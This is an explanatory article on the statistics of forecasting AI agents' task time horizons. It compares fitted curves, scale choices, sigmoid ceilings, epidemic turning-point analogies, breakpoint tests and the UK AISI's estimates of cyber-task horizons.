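The most important part of f for a forecast has not been measured. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and many danger thresholds lie beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line. If ability improved steadily, another flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly, and a steep one would make them stall.

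The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In a March note, METR estimates that 80 percent of the task times that researchers guessed rather than measured are within a factor of four of the true value. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are probably too high. Correcting for this might lower the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses how uncertain that figure is. ErnestScribbler found a bias in the opposite direction, since counting people's failed attempts as evidence that tasks take longer raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR also cites a warning from its researcher Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the times for long tasks alone could distort measurements of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

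### The curve inside each time horizon

Every point on METR's chart comes from a fitted curve of its own, which relates success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler one, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time:

p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50 percent horizon, h, then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. This pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, even though it uses one constant per model instead of two.

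Hamilton (2026) then tried a more general curve, the Weibull, which is standard in studies of survival times:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's half-life curve. With k below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and a k of about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably isn't constant.

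A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from their mistakes, or only that some tasks are harder per minute than others, a possibility Ord raised in the original paper. If an agent has a constant failure rate on each task but the rates differ between tasks, the hard tasks end in failure early, and the average rate over all tasks appears to fall.

The next table shows what each curve implies for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours. The last column shows how long after models reach a given task length at 50 percent reliability they reach it at 99 percent, assuming horizons double every seven months and the curves keep their shape.

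| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task | Delay from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% | 3.6 years |
| Logistic, β = 0.86 | 2.0 hours | 2.9 minutes | 23% | 4.5 years |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% | 5.9 years |

The 80 percent horizons differ by about a factor of two, and the 99 percent horizons by a factor of 17. The logistic and the Weibull are further apart in Hamilton's fits than in the table, and Ord gives the Weibull's 99 percent horizon as a twentieth of the logistic's. The data are not enough to choose between the two curves. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven, because the curves are almost identical between 20 and 80 percent success, where most of the information lies.

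How much this matters for danger depends on the attacker. Someone who can easily retry a failed break-in needs only a modest success rate, while an operation that one mistake would expose needs a high one. For the second kind of threat, the dates in the table differ by more than two years even if the growth trend is known exactly.

METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons. Its January note estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent mislabelled or broken. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent and seem to have no 99 percent horizon. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it publishes. Hamilton's results give this some support, since k showed no clear relation to model capability.

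The matching trends at 50 and 80 percent are weaker support than they seem. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, calls the match a puzzle, because 80 percent reliability might well be harder to improve. In Ord's model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, which would explain the match. But METR fits each model's whole success curve with two constants and reads both horizons from that curve, so the 80 percent horizon is not an independent measurement. If every model had the same β, the two trends would be parallel by construction.

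The choice of curve also affects the 50 percent horizon. When METR's March note compared alternatives for Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and 2 at 80 percent. Surprisingly, in one check, replacing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes lowered its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failure on very easy tasks, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Without them, the curve is steeper and falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

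Of the models METR checked, only Opus 4.6 lost much of its horizon in this way, because it was closest to the limit of the task suite. Such distortions are worrying for anyone looking for a bend in the trend, because they most affect the newest points, where an acceleration would have to show up.

Other explanations of the success curve fit about as well. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats each attempt as a contest between the AI and the task, each with a rating as in chess, which produces METR's logistic curve. Ududec keeps the chain of steps but lets the chance of failure vary along it. That model accounts for similarities between AIs that METR's logistic misses, but not for similarities between tasks.

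Changing the definition of success can also change the growth curve. METR measures the length of task a model can complete at a fixed success rate, but people also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing models' success rates with people's at each task length, and argues that the evidence for superexponential growth is stronger on this measure.

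The Weibull curve shows why that could happen. Suppose people complete half of 1.5-hour tasks and have k = 0.37, while models have k = 0.6. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 3 hours does better than people on tasks of up to 9 hours. With a horizon of 6 hours, it does better on tasks of up to 56 hours. Each doubling of METR's horizon therefore multiplies the human-relative horizon by about six. If the models' k also fell to 0.37, models would do better than people at every task length and the human-relative horizon would be infinite, while METR's horizon stayed at 6 hours. The human data are weak, however, and METR has played them down because participants had little incentive to finish long tasks, which would make people look less reliable than they are.

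### Errors in hours and errors in doublings

Even when analysts agree on the scale, the curve that fits best can depend on how they measure errors. The usual method, least squares, picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, which can be measured in minutes or in logarithms of minutes. The table compares two curves with made-up horizons for five models. One curve is an exponential that quadruples every year, and the other is a hyperbola with k = 2 that becomes infinite after 4.8 years.

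| Year | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 320 | 256 | 320 |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | | 4,096 | 285 |
| Sum of squared errors, in doublings | | 0.1 | 14 |

The hyperbola fits better by a factor of 14 when error is measured in minutes, because the exponential misses the last model's horizon by about an hour and the other errors add little. When error is measured in doublings, the exponential fits better by a factor of more than 100, because the hyperbola puts the first model's horizon at nine times its real value.

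Comparing curves fitted on different scales can be misleading. A 2025 LessWrong post fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons and an exponential to their logarithms, then compared all the errors in raw units. This put the exponential at a disadvantage, because its fit had minimised errors in the logarithms. The hyperbolas had much smaller errors, and the post suggested that horizons could become infinite between late 2025 and late 2026.

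Another user refitted the exponential in raw units, and its squared error fell from about six times that of the k = 2 hyperbola to about half. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted in logarithms. The original author accepted the correction, and the dates suggested for an infinite horizon have since passed without one. But the same user found that a double exponential, which grows faster, and an S-shaped curve fitted about as well, so the correction did not prove that growth is exponential.

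Time horizons are better fitted with logarithmic errors than raw ones because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional, a factor of two or more in each direction. With raw errors, the newest one or two models determine the fit, although their horizons are the least certain. A plain logarithmic fit gives every model equal weight however wide its uncertainty interval, so giving less weight to the models with the widest intervals would improve it.

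### Gaps in the public record

A carefully chosen scale helps only if the data on it are comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public evidence up to 12 August 2026, using 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. The study was originally meant to forecast capability milestones, but the records were inadequate for that.

Training compute was available for 43 of the systems and a METR horizon for 26, but a curve of time horizon against compute would rest on only the seven systems that had both. Companies had mostly withheld compute figures for closed models, including every 2026 release in the sample, and none of the 35 open-weight models had a METR horizon. The gaps depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they are not random.

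Revising a benchmark can also change the shape of a trend. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its 170-task and its 228-task suites. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The larger suite therefore gives a shorter doubling time, as METR found, and joining old-suite measurements of early models to new-suite measurements of recent ones would produce a bend where the two sets meet.

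Whether a revised test stretches the scale can depend on the units. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, Costa fitted a line relating new scores to old. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test only shifts scores up or down. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in percentage points and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test of the method because the two tests differ in content as well as difficulty. Six or seven shared systems can reveal only large distortions. Reliably detecting a 10 percent change in slope would take roughly 23 to 31 systems.

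The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit (73 percent). These 52 share tasks, scoring and statistical methods, so an error in any of these could affect them all, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their large share partly reflects how Costa chose the sample, which was built to analyse compute and capability, not as a census. The missing overlap between compute and horizons is harder to attribute to the sampling, because an outside forecaster would find the same gap.

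Costa recommends a portfolio of measures, such as computing resources, reliability, safety and results in real workplaces, rather than another single score. Costa also advises linking the old and new versions of a revised benchmark through a common set of systems or test questions, chosen to span the range of earlier scores and different model families.

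## Why early data cannot show where growth will level off

No growth continues forever, so the exponential trend in time horizons will bend at some point. A danger forecast depends on whether it bends before or after models reach the dangerous level. But even with a well-chosen scale and complete records, a forecaster can learn almost nothing in advance about where growth will level off, because an S-curve stays very close to an exponential for most of its rise.

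### The gap between an S-curve and an exponential

The logistic curve from the first section is y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), with a ceiling K and an inflection point at t = m. Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is almost exactly this exponential:

E = K·e^(r(t − m))

Rewriting the logistic curve in terms of E gives:

y = E / (1 + E/K)

The gap between the logistic curve and the early exponential above it, as a share of the exponential, is (E − y)/E. This simplifies to y/K, the share of the ceiling that the logistic curve has already reached.

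| Early exponential E | Logistic value y | Gap | Doublings behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 0.99% of the ceiling | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 100% (inflection point) | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 400% | 80% | 80% | 2.3 |

With perfect measurements, three points would be enough to calculate all three constants, including the ceiling, but small errors make the calculated ceiling unreliable. Suppose that a model's true horizon is 12 hours, the true ceiling is 132 hours, and the analyst knows the early exponential, which has reached 13.2 hours. If the measured horizon is 10 percent too low, the calculation gives a ceiling of 59 hours. If the measurement is 10 percent too high, it falls exactly on the exponential, and the calculation gives no ceiling.

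METR's errors are much larger than 10 percent. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but the top of the interval is 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate. A single measurement this uncertain can't rule out the exponential until the exponential is 5.5 times as high as the logistic curve. By then the horizon is at 82 percent of its ceiling, and the inflection point is more than two doubling times in the past.

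Combining many models reduces the noise, but the analyst has to estimate the early exponential from the same data. Suppose ten hypothetical models are released one early doubling time apart and measured without error, and the newest has a horizon at a third of the ceiling. The best straight line through the logarithms of their horizons has a doubling time only 5 percent longer than the true early one. The newest model is 33 percent below the early exponential but only about 15 percent below the fitted line, and the other nine are closer to the line, so most analysts would call it a good exponential fit.

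### How far off fitted ceilings usually are

Researchers who forecast sales and technologies encountered this problem decades ago. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Modis and Alain Debecker fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to see how well they recovered the true constants. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be below 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent. The first condition means waiting until the inflection point, and METR's horizon estimates are far less accurate than the second requires.

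After some 15,000 to 20,000 fits to historical data, Modis warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that logistic fits are "generally biased toward a low ceiling" whatever program the analyst uses, and that noise makes the bias worse. Modis compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

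Modis also thinks a forecaster needs a reason to expect an S-curve, such as the fact that the thing being forecast multiplies while competing for a limited resource. A good fit can serve as that reason only if the data already cover a large part of the curve.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

METR had set the logistic curve aside because it saw no slowdown. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged that decision in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to the 50 percent horizons of 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper, and they concluded that a plateau soon was at least plausible.

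They also proposed a reason. On their account, progress in base models slowed when further scaling became too expensive, and training models to reason then kept the overall trend going. Their second model multiplies the two contributions:

h = c·B(t)·(1 + w·R(t))

Here h is the horizon, c and w are constants, B is the ability of the base model, and R is the contribution of reasoning. R is zero for models without reasoning. B and R each follow their own sigmoid over time. The fit puts the inflection point for B at 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for R at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

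A theorem in the paper describes what happens when k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points multiply. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each factor that levels off stops contributing, and the growth rate falls by one unit. Between the first and last inflection points, with a spacing of α, the product is roughly:

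f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which declines steadily to zero. After the last inflection point, the product stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues describe the middle stage as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base. With ten factors, the doubling time is twice as long once five have levelled off. But METR's doubling times have shortened since 2024, so the theorem's simplified version doesn't match the recent trend. The fitted model can match it, because the factor 1 + w·R equals 1 until reasoning arrives and then adds new growth.

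The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error on the same models used to fit them. The right-hand column shows the square root of each value, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
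| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row shows that this ranking means little. A model with two exponentials turns into a single exponential when w is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's. It scored eight times worse because the researchers fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. METR's line minimised errors in logarithms, and only the single sigmoid minimised the raw errors that the table reports.

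Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison unfair. They also say that their curves have more constants than METR's, that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply, and that dividing AI progress into base models and reasoning is coarse. They regard continued exponential growth as plausible and present their work as an alternative, not a rebuttal. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the aim stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. This version adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate such forecasts.

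### Testing the sigmoid against later models

The paper doesn't state a ceiling for the single sigmoid, but the inflection date implies one, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, and therefore a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues put o3 at around 110 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to about 3.7 hours.

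When the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling the sigmoid implies. On 19 December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the paper's 15 models, with a horizon of about five hours. That estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, so it could not refute the sigmoid alone. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of that estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

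METR had by then switched to its larger task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 5.5 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from November in which models including GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take people about a working week, with the horizon still doubling about every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is more than ten times the original ceiling and about seven times the corrected one. A general error in the human task times cannot explain why the sigmoid's ceiling was too low, because it would shift the ceiling along with the later horizons.

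The combined curve did better, but it also looks too low. By July 2026 both of its sigmoids are past their inflection points, so each can at most double from there, and the whole curve can at most quadruple. If METR's line starts at o3's 110 minutes and doubles every seven months, it reaches about 8 hours that July, so the combined curve can level off at no more than about 32 hours. Its ceiling is probably much lower, since base ability had been levelling off for a year and a half. Changes in METR's tasks might explain the difference between 32 and 40 hours, so this curve has not failed as clearly as the single sigmoid.

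Measuring errors in raw minutes largely explains the early inflection date. Between o3 and GPT-5, horizons rose by about 0.4 minutes a day. A logistic curve with that slope at its midpoint and a ceiling of 3.4 hours initially doubles every three months. For GPT-2, in February 2019, this curve predicts a horizon of about 0.2 milliseconds, but METR measured two seconds, which is 13 doublings longer. That error is only 0.03 minutes, so it had little effect on the fit. In effect, a handful of models from 2024 and 2025 determined the curve, and their horizons rose almost linearly over that short period.

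The predicted date was wrong, but the idea of stacked S-curves could still be right. A series of technologies that each level off can together produce steady exponential growth if new ones keep arriving in time. Modis describes such cascades in business and suggests that a successor should ideally be 3 percent complete when the old process is about 90 percent complete. If AI progress works this way, continued growth depends on further advances as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect such advances, and that METR's exponential implicitly assumes they will continue.

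The assumption that growth will continue has some basis. Marketing staff once asked Modis what would happen to a sales forecast if a competitor launched a powerful new product. He asked how often that had happened during the period covered by the data. It had happened many times, so the fitted trend already reflected such launches. METR's trend since 2019 likewise reflects the arrival of reasoning models and many smaller advances. A forecaster who expects growth to end needs a reason to think that such advances will become rarer or smaller.

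### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics are the standard example of S-shaped growth, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested how well anyone can predict a turning point. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares et al., 2020) concludes that researchers cannot forecast the peak of an epidemic while it is still spreading.

In a standard epidemic model, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. One extension also lets susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. At the start, each infected person infects R₀ others. As confinement takes effect, that number falls towards R₀·p/(p + q). If it ends up below 1, the epidemic peaks and shrinks. If it stays above 1, cases keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few susceptible people are left to sustain the growth. Growth slows in both cases, so a slowdown doesn't prove that a peak is coming.

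Castro and colleagues fitted this model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The fitted model matched the past data well, but it implied a 26 percent chance that confinement would produce a peak and a 74 percent chance that confinement would only slow the growth. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. Even with data from after the peak, the predicted end of the epidemic was uncertain by about three months.

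Even when the team generated complete, noise-free cases from its own equations and fitted only the growth phase, the possible futures spread widely. In principle, perfect data from a known equation would determine its constants exactly, but the fitting method allowed for some error, as it has to with real data. The effects of small differences in the constants then grew exponentially. Using more data points did not always narrow the forecast.

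A logistic curve can't represent growth that slows down and then continues, so an analyst who fits one to a slowing trend has assumed that growth is approaching a ceiling. In AI, a longer doubling time after some technology matures could be the start of a plateau or just slower exponential growth.

The best-known American COVID-19 forecast of spring 2020 used a curve with a built-in turning point. To make it, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, fitted a scaled normal distribution to cumulative deaths. According to *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, which used a similar method, the curve's constants are the final number of deaths, the day of the peak and the steepness of the rise. The curve is S-shaped, and the daily deaths it implies rise and fall symmetrically. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics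 Away from Peaks* points out that if the peak is two weeks away, the model predicts that cases will return to today's level in four weeks and fall fast after that.

Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reported that, at the end of March, the model predicted deaths would peak on 15 April, with 2,271 that day. The model's forecast of total deaths changed several times that spring.

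| Forecast made | Deaths | Period | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 | Through August | 38,000 to 162,000 |
| Early April | 60,000 | To 4 August | |
| A week or so later | 68,000 | To 4 August | 30,188 to 175,965 |
| End of April | 72,433 | To 4 August | About 60,000 to 115,000 |
| 20 May, with a new model | 143,357 | Through August | 115,378 to 207,364 |

The first and last rows come from IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020). The April figures come from the broadcaster KQED and from the Cato Institute, which quotes the news site STAT. US deaths passed 60,000 on 29 April, more than three months before the date in the early April forecast. The country had reported 199,213 deaths by 21 September, according to *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*.

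IHME attributes the jump in May mainly to a change in circumstances. Its first model assumed that every state would keep strict social distancing at least until the end of May, and many did not. That is a fair defence of the first forecast, but the model's curve could not represent the long, flat peaks that came instead of a quick, symmetric decline. On 4 May, the institute therefore added a model of how the disease spreads.

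The stated ranges were also too narrow. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) explain in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* that the method treated the errors on successive days as independent. Those errors were bound to be correlated, because each day's cumulative total includes the previous day's.

*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared models whose forecasts were public and dated, and found that the models generally predicted that deaths would peak earlier than they did. The typical error in the peak's date was 13 days for forecasts made a week ahead and 30 days for forecasts made eight weeks ahead. IHME's curve fit did relatively well on this test, with an error of 27 days at eight weeks.

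Modelling how a disease spreads does not guarantee a better forecast. Sudhakar and colleagues found that a University of Texas model of this kind predicted too many hospital patients, especially during surges. A model in which infections keep multiplying will predict too many of them when people respond to the danger by staying at home, and a symmetric curve will predict too few when people go out again.

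Forecasters who stated more uncertainty did better at giving ranges that included the outcome. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes five surveys, conducted between 16 March and 4 May 2020, in which experts predicted how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would report by the end of the year. Their combined estimates ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000, well below the eventual 336,802, but all five 90 percent intervals included that number. Little was known at the time, so the intervals were very wide, with lower ends between 6,000 and 118,000 and upper ends between 517,000 and 1.7 million.

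### Forecasting without a visible ceiling

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the Pennsylvania sigmoid as its main example. Alexander accepts the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, but he objects to using it as a reason to expect that a trend will stop before some alarming level, because it doesn't specify when the trend will bend. In two other examples, forecasters repeatedly predicted a bend that did not come. The United Nations projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters projected that the growth of solar power would stall.

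Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. The rule assumes that the trend is observed at a random point in its life. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is t/(t + s). Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22 percent, and the chance within seven years is 50 percent.

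The result depends on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. In the essay, the rule is based on the time since the trend last changed. METR's doubling time shortened around 2024, so by late 2026 the current pace was about two years old, and the same formula gives a 50 percent chance that it changes within another two years. The rule doesn't distinguish between a slowdown and a further acceleration. It is a reasonable guard against announcing a plateau without evidence, but a weak basis for predicting when one will occur.

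The best reply to Alexander is that forecasters sometimes know enough about a process to work out its limits before the curve bends. His own example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A good engineer could have calculated roughly where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander concedes that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it, and he asks anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to show a model of data centre growth and algorithmic progress.

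*METR Time Horizons* bases its prediction of a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 on spending on reinforcement learning, not on the shape of the curve. The post estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of computing power, companies could increase spending on it much faster than their total budgets. If the total grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 2 percent of it, spending on reinforcement learning can grow 25-fold a year for two years before it reaches 50 percent of the total. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total.

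Growing tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace reported in November 2026, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. The forecast could still come true by the end of 2027. Unlike a fitted ceiling, it is based on a cause that others can check if companies disclose how they divide their computing power.

A limit on inputs also usually implies slower growth rather than a fixed ceiling, and the difference is large for a danger forecast. The single sigmoid implied that models would never reach a horizon of four hours. If growth instead falls back from tenfold to threefold a year, the horizon still grows a hundredfold, but in 4.2 years rather than two.

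## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace

Forecasters can misread a trend by expecting it to end too soon or by making too much of a few models that beat it. Several models released in 2026 beat the trends fitted to earlier models. Such results may reflect chance, a one-off gain after which progress continues at the old pace, or a change in the pace itself. The forecast date for reaching a dangerous level of capability depends on which explanation is right.

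### Three regressions

Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a time horizon, so that adding 1 to y doubles the horizon. The three explanations are then:

- Noise: y = a + b·t + e
- Jump: y = a + b·t + J·D + e
- New slope: y = a + b·t + c·(t − s)·D + e

Here t is time, a and b are the level and slope of the old trend, and e is the error. The suspected break comes at date s, and D is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. J is the height of the jump, and c is the change in slope. A fourth equation includes both J and c.

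In an invented example, horizons have been doubling every eight months. The old trend predicts a horizon of 1 hour for today's best model, but testers measure 2 hours. Any change in the trend happened six months ago. In the table's mixed case, half of the extra doubling comes from a jump and half from a steeper slope.

| Explanation | Doubling time from now on | Horizon in 6 months | Horizon in 12 months | Time until 32 hours |
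|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 months | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours | 40 months |
| Jump | 8 months | 3.4 hours | 5.7 hours | 32 months |
| Half jump, half new slope | 4.8 months | 4.8 hours | 11 hours | 19 months |
| New slope | 3.4 months | 6.7 hours | 23 hours | 14 months |

After a year, the highest forecast is eight times the lowest. A jump brings the date for every later threshold forward by the same eight months. A steeper slope brings the date forward by more when the threshold is higher, by 26 months for a threshold of 32 hours and 49 months for one of 1,024 hours.

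One model released after the break isn't enough to tell a jump from a new slope, because either equation can fit it exactly. Two such models are enough to calculate both J and c, but the mixed equation then fits both models exactly whatever their horizons are, so the fit can't show whether the equation is wrong.

Forecasters often wait for a second surprise before revising a forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes giving little weight to Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beating expectations, since some models are bound to be large jumps, and then revising the forecast when Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. A second high result is good evidence against noise but weaker evidence for a new slope, because after a one-off jump every later model is above the old line too. A new slope would show up as a gap that keeps growing. In the example, the gap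 six months from now is one doubling after a jump and two doublings with a new slope. That difference is about the same size as METR's usual error on one model, which is about one doubling in each direction.

A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast.

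### Breakpoints chosen after the fact

Analysts usually pick the date s by looking at the chart, which makes a break look better supported than it is. Suppose a test for a break at one fixed date gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If tests at different dates were independent, an analyst who tried ten and reported the best one would get a false alarm about 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but it is still well above 5 percent. An analyst who picks a date by eye has in effect searched many dates too, even if they test only one. A date that comes from outside the data, such as the release of the first reasoning models, is safer, provided the analyst didn't choose the event after noticing the bend.

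A common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which charges an equation for every constant it fits:

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

RSS is the sum of squared errors, n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted constants. The equation with the lower BIC is preferred. With 14 models, one extra constant has to cut the squared error by 17 percent to be worth including. A new slope at a date chosen from the data adds two constants, c and s, and has to cut the error by 31 percent. Adding a jump as well raises the required cut to 43 percent. An analyst who forgets to count the date as a constant will test the new slope against the 17 percent threshold instead of the 31 percent one.

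Even with the correct parameter count, BIC's penalty for a free date s is a little too small. The search can move s to wherever the noise bends, which improves a chance fit more than an ordinary constant does. BIC also assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't true of models tested on the same tasks.

A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, ran this comparison on the logarithms of METR's record-setting horizons and found that a line with a bend had a clearly lower BIC than a straight one. That is fair evidence that the change isn't just noise, though a commenter noted that the break could be moved to mid-2024. But it doesn't show that a bend fits better than a jump, which would require fitting the jump too.

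### Britain's estimates for hacking tasks

The UK's AISI ran into this problem with its estimates of cyber ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. Task lengths come from timed attempts by human experts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

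AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The later figure covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to 45 minutes at the first pace and 94 minutes at the second.

AISI checked whether any one model was responsible for the faster estimate by leaving out models one at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible. But this check can't rule out a jump that several models share. Suppose nine models come out two months apart and horizons double every eight months, except that the last three models all benefit from a one-off gain of one extra doubling. A straight line fitted to all nine gives a doubling time of 5 months. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.7 and 5.2 months, so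 the estimate looks stable even though the underlying doubling time is eight months.

Then AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the two models were well above both trends. AISI could not measure how far above, which would help to distinguish a one-off jump from a new slope. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth too once AISI lifted its usual limit on output. With so few failures on the longest tasks, AISI had almost no data for estimating the task length at which success rates would start to fall.

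AISI usually limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It keeps this limit because success rates without it are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate, and because a fixed budget makes models from different years comparable. However, the capped series probably understates recent growth. On more complex tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving beyond that, especially for recent models.

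The six long tasks are another weak point because AISI has only a few human completion times for them. An error confined to those tasks would affect only the newest models and could produce a jump where there was none. The scale may also contribute to the jump. If AISI's tasks have a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's, a model with a 16-minute horizon would need little extra ability to reach 30 minutes.

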